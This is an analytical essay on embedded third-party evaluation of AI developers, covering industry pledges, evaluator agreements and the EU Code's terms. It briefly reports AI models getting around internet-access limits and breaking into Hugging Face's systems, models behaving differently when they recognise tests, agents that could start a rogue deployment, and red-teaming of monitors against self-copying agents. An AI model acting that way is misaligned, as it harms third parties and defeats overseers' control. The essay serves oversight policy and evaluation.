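Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that isn't enough. Companies use their models internally long before they sell them, so a model could cause serious harm before any outsider sees it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator cannot judge by sending prompts. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

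An incident in 2026 strongly supports the first point. During internal testing, OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outside test of the finished product would have come too late to prevent this. The Code's requirement could also come too late, because it calls for outside evaluation at least before a model goes on the market, and the developer's staff may have been using the model for months by then. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished after the company had begun using the model widely in-house, whereas xAI completed its tests of Grok 4 before wide in-house use began.

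Embedded evaluation gives outsiders employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Charnock and colleagues date the first example to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The attacks exposed several previously unknown weaknesses.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Working on site helped them less than it might have, because the agreement still excluded some of the most useful evidence.

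Between those two visits, in May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators used the companies' most capable internal models and saw unpublished information, such as how the companies used those models. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on its own without human knowledge. The companies had no right to approve the final report, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy article. Meta took part in this outside assessment of unreleased models even though it had refused to sign the Code.

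### What leaders and evaluators called for

In September 2026 the heads of several developers publicly backed embedded evaluation. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to it, and Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft made a much weaker promise, signalling only general support.

The AI Evaluator Forum responded on 18 September with its open letter, which sets five minimum conditions:

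- Evaluators should be independent of frontier developers, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.
- Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence. The company may redact only within a limited time and to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
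- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that they can rely on even after publishing them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

The funding condition deals with the commercial pressure that the Code largely leaves alone. The letter doesn't say who should provide the money, however.

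The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's general standard for third-party evaluations, as an example of how to standardise such conditions. METR's Frontier Risk Report was an early use of the standard, and the evaluators Transluce and SecureBio have also adopted it. Because AEF-1 is voluntary, an evaluator can refuse work that does not meet the standard's terms on access or publication, but cannot use it to force a developer to offer better terms.

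Three days after the letter, GovAI published the more detailed proposal by Charnock and colleagues. Under this proposal, a company would give evaluators any information they asked for unless it told them a specific reason for refusing. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings just because it disliked them, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Serious concerns that the company left unresolved would go to its board or another oversight body and, as the practice matured, to a government body.

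Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators inside a company may see secrets unrelated to their work. They suggest vetting, supervision, separate work areas, limits on what evaluators can take away, and waiting periods before they can take certain other jobs. But on-site testing lets the company keep its most sensitive systems on its own premises, under stronger physical controls than remote testing allows. On that view, a developer worried about theft has a reason to invite evaluators on site rather than give them less access.

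Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising evaluations around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator tries to confirm or disprove. For example, a developer might claim that its monitors would catch an agent trying to copy itself to another server. The evaluator could then build such an agent and see whether the monitors catch it. This gives the evaluator a clear task and makes evasive answers easier to spot, but the developer can still leave its weakest assumptions out of its claims.

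The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that such claims are ready for verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough to test. If the verdict rests on expert judgement, other experts can challenge it only if they see the evidence. Redaction therefore matters more here than in a financial audit with agreed rules.

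### The first large agreements

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic expects evaluators to be expert in assessing frontier models and independent of the company they evaluate, which includes holding no shares in it. These expectations resemble parts of the Code's tests, but Anthropic decides who meets them.

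Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and a place to work in its offices. The company could not veto their conclusions, as Boero emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it could require redactions, as EconoTimes emphasised in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's first report under the arrangement shows how the two terms work together.

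In its report on the speed of Anthropic's research, METR could state its main conclusions but had to leave out much of its best evidence. The report included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private. METR also noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra worries about this situation, because another expert might interpret the evidence differently but cannot see it.

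Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which was broader than the right in the Forum's letter. Anthropic's stated reason, that the material could help other developers move faster, might still fall within the letter's exception for intellectual property. If read that broadly, the exception would cover nearly all of an AI company's research results.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main terms. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims about whether the company's models could covertly work against it:

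1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For the first stage, Apollo gets selected public and unreleased models, saved versions from training, relevant training data and monitoring records, and can talk with researchers. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

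The rule for interviews is stricter: Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team switched off a monitor for a week to finish a training run. Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap. Otherwise, OpenAI can decline to confirm the story, and Apollo can report only that it declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and faulty memories, but it also lets the company control whether Apollo can publish facts that only OpenAI staff know.

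METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work looks more like contract research than an outside check. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

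Mowshowitz approves of the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged on 12 September. OpenAI presents the terms as fulfilling a different pledge, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Altman's pledge was broader than the one in the Accord. The terms provide selected records from a selected training run, which is less than many employees can see, and nobody can make OpenAI provide more.

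### The terms side by side

The table compares the Code with ordinary voluntary testing before release and with the newer embedded arrangements. Individual agreements vary, and many of their terms are unpublished.

| Term | The Code | Ordinary voluntary testing | Embedded evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | The developer appoints before release and selects under published criteria afterwards | The developer invites a private evaluator or agrees terms with a government institute | The developer chooses its partners |
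| Qualification | Expertise, information security and agreement to protect commercial secrets, as well as independence | No common test | Set by each company; the Forum's letter adds rules on independence |
| Vetting | Background checks for people who could reach unreleased parameters; otherwise "appropriate" security | Mostly unpublished | Mostly unpublished; GovAI recommends vetting and waiting periods |
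| Confidentiality | Protection of commercial secrets, where access to them is needed | Often a non-disclosure agreement for the period before release | A right to redact confidential or, at Anthropic, any non-public information |
| Depth of access | "Adequate", which can include activations, gradients and a helpful-only version | At most a helpful-only or base version without filters, among the four companies compared | Can include internal models, training data, source code, monitoring records and staff |
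| Time | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | From about a week to more than five weeks | From six days to four months, or an open-ended arrangement |
| Publication | No time limit on delay before release; normally no more than 30 business days after it | Often after company review or approval | Evaluators publish conclusions; the company can remove evidence |
| Retaliation | A promise against legal and technical retaliation after release | No known general protection | The Forum's letter asks for legal protection and secure funding |
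| If the developer refuses | It must justify an exemption to the AI Office and may face action under the Act | Public criticism | Public criticism, sharper if it has made a public pledge |

### Where the Code leaves less discretion

The biggest change is that a developer can no longer choose which risks outsiders examine. OpenAI's nine testers of GPT-5 covered biology, cyberattacks and deception, but OpenAI could have left out any of these without giving a reason. Under the Code, a signatory that finds a systemic risk in its model must have outsiders test for it or qualify for an exemption.

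The Code also narrows the field of acceptable testers. Under a voluntary arrangement, nobody had to check whether testers were independent. One of the nine testers was Microsoft's red team. Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI and sells it computing power, so it benefits when OpenAI does well. Its engineers may be excellent at breaking safeguards, but OpenAI would struggle to present them as independent external evaluators under the Code.

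The Code also gives the evaluator control over the test records. OpenAI offered not to keep them if the evaluator asked and it was technically feasible, but under the Code it would need the evaluator's permission to keep them before a release. A developer whose systems make it hard not to keep the records has to change those systems or persuade the evaluator to give permission.

The Code changes the terms for publishing results most after a model's release. OpenAI already let evaluators publish independent tests of a released model without approval, but those tests use the version that anyone can buy. Under Measure 3.5, selected evaluators also get the version with the fewest safeguards, and the 30-day limit on delaying publication still applies. A company therefore cannot offer them deeper access in exchange for a longer delay.

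### Where little changes

Under either system, developers choose their evaluators and can pass over one because its last report was harsh, rarely having to admit it. Anthropic has not obviously done this. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had given METR unpublished material for the review, and by October it was giving METR far more. This is encouraging evidence about one company, but neither its agreement with METR nor the Code guarantees similar treatment for the next critical evaluator.

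The Code and the voluntary agreements treat publication before release similarly. A signatory could copy OpenAI's approval clause into a contract under Appendix 3.5, as long as it did not use the clause to control the evaluator's conclusions. It could also redact as much evidence as Anthropic did. The voluntary agreements are better for readers in one respect, because METR and Apollo secured the right to say how redactions affected their findings. An evaluator working under the Code has to negotiate for that right.

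### Where voluntary practice goes further

Embedded evaluators can examine things that the Code's outside evaluators may never see. A test for hidden dangerous abilities will not show that staff ignored a monitor's warnings, or that an agent had more permissions than anyone intended. An outside evaluator could ask for internal records that bear on the systemic risks the Code requires the developer to assess, but the Code does not clearly entitle the evaluator to interview engineers or watch how the company uses a model before release.

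The Forum's letter is also stricter than the Code about who may test a model, because it rules out evaluators that a competitor owns or governs.

None of this lets a developer skip the Code's ordinary tests. Suppose METR works inside a company all year, studying whether the company's agents could escape control, and the company releases a new model in March. METR's work might count as the outside evaluation for loss of control if METR tested that model well enough. But METR would not have tested whether the model could help a novice grow a virus, so the company would still need a biology evaluator.

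Embedded work may give an evaluator access to the company's secrets, but it can weaken the Code's protection for test questions. An evaluator who works on the company's network will find it hard to keep the questions from the company's security tools.

### How voluntary terms could become expected ones

The AI Office will discuss embedded evaluation at an online workshop in January 2027. In its call of 27 November, the European Commission asks which qualifications embedded evaluators should have beyond those it discussed in July, what they should be able to see, and for how long. It also asks on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report, and how the report should show what is missing.

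Two of the questions address problems that evaluators already have. Confidentiality agreements may prevent an organisation from showing its best work, so the Commission asks how such work could count towards the organisation's record. It also asks who could grade embedded evaluators and suggests a regulator such as the AI Office as one possibility.

Applicants must submit a proposal, and the Commission particularly wants to hear from people who have carried out embedded evaluations, plan to do so soon or have published ideas about them. That favours organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and GovAI. METR already evaluates developers' models and gives the AI Office technical assistance. The few people with experience of this work will therefore have a large part in describing good practice, and may later have to meet that standard themselves.

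The workshop cannot add duties to the Code, but it could affect what the existing ones require. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, and the Commission says the workshop will discuss the state of the art in embedded evaluation. A developer that let METR read its monitoring logs in 2026 would have trouble arguing in 2027 that no outsider could safely see them. The AI Office could then ask companies that have not embedded their evaluators why outsiders cannot safely see their logs, even though those companies never made a pledge.
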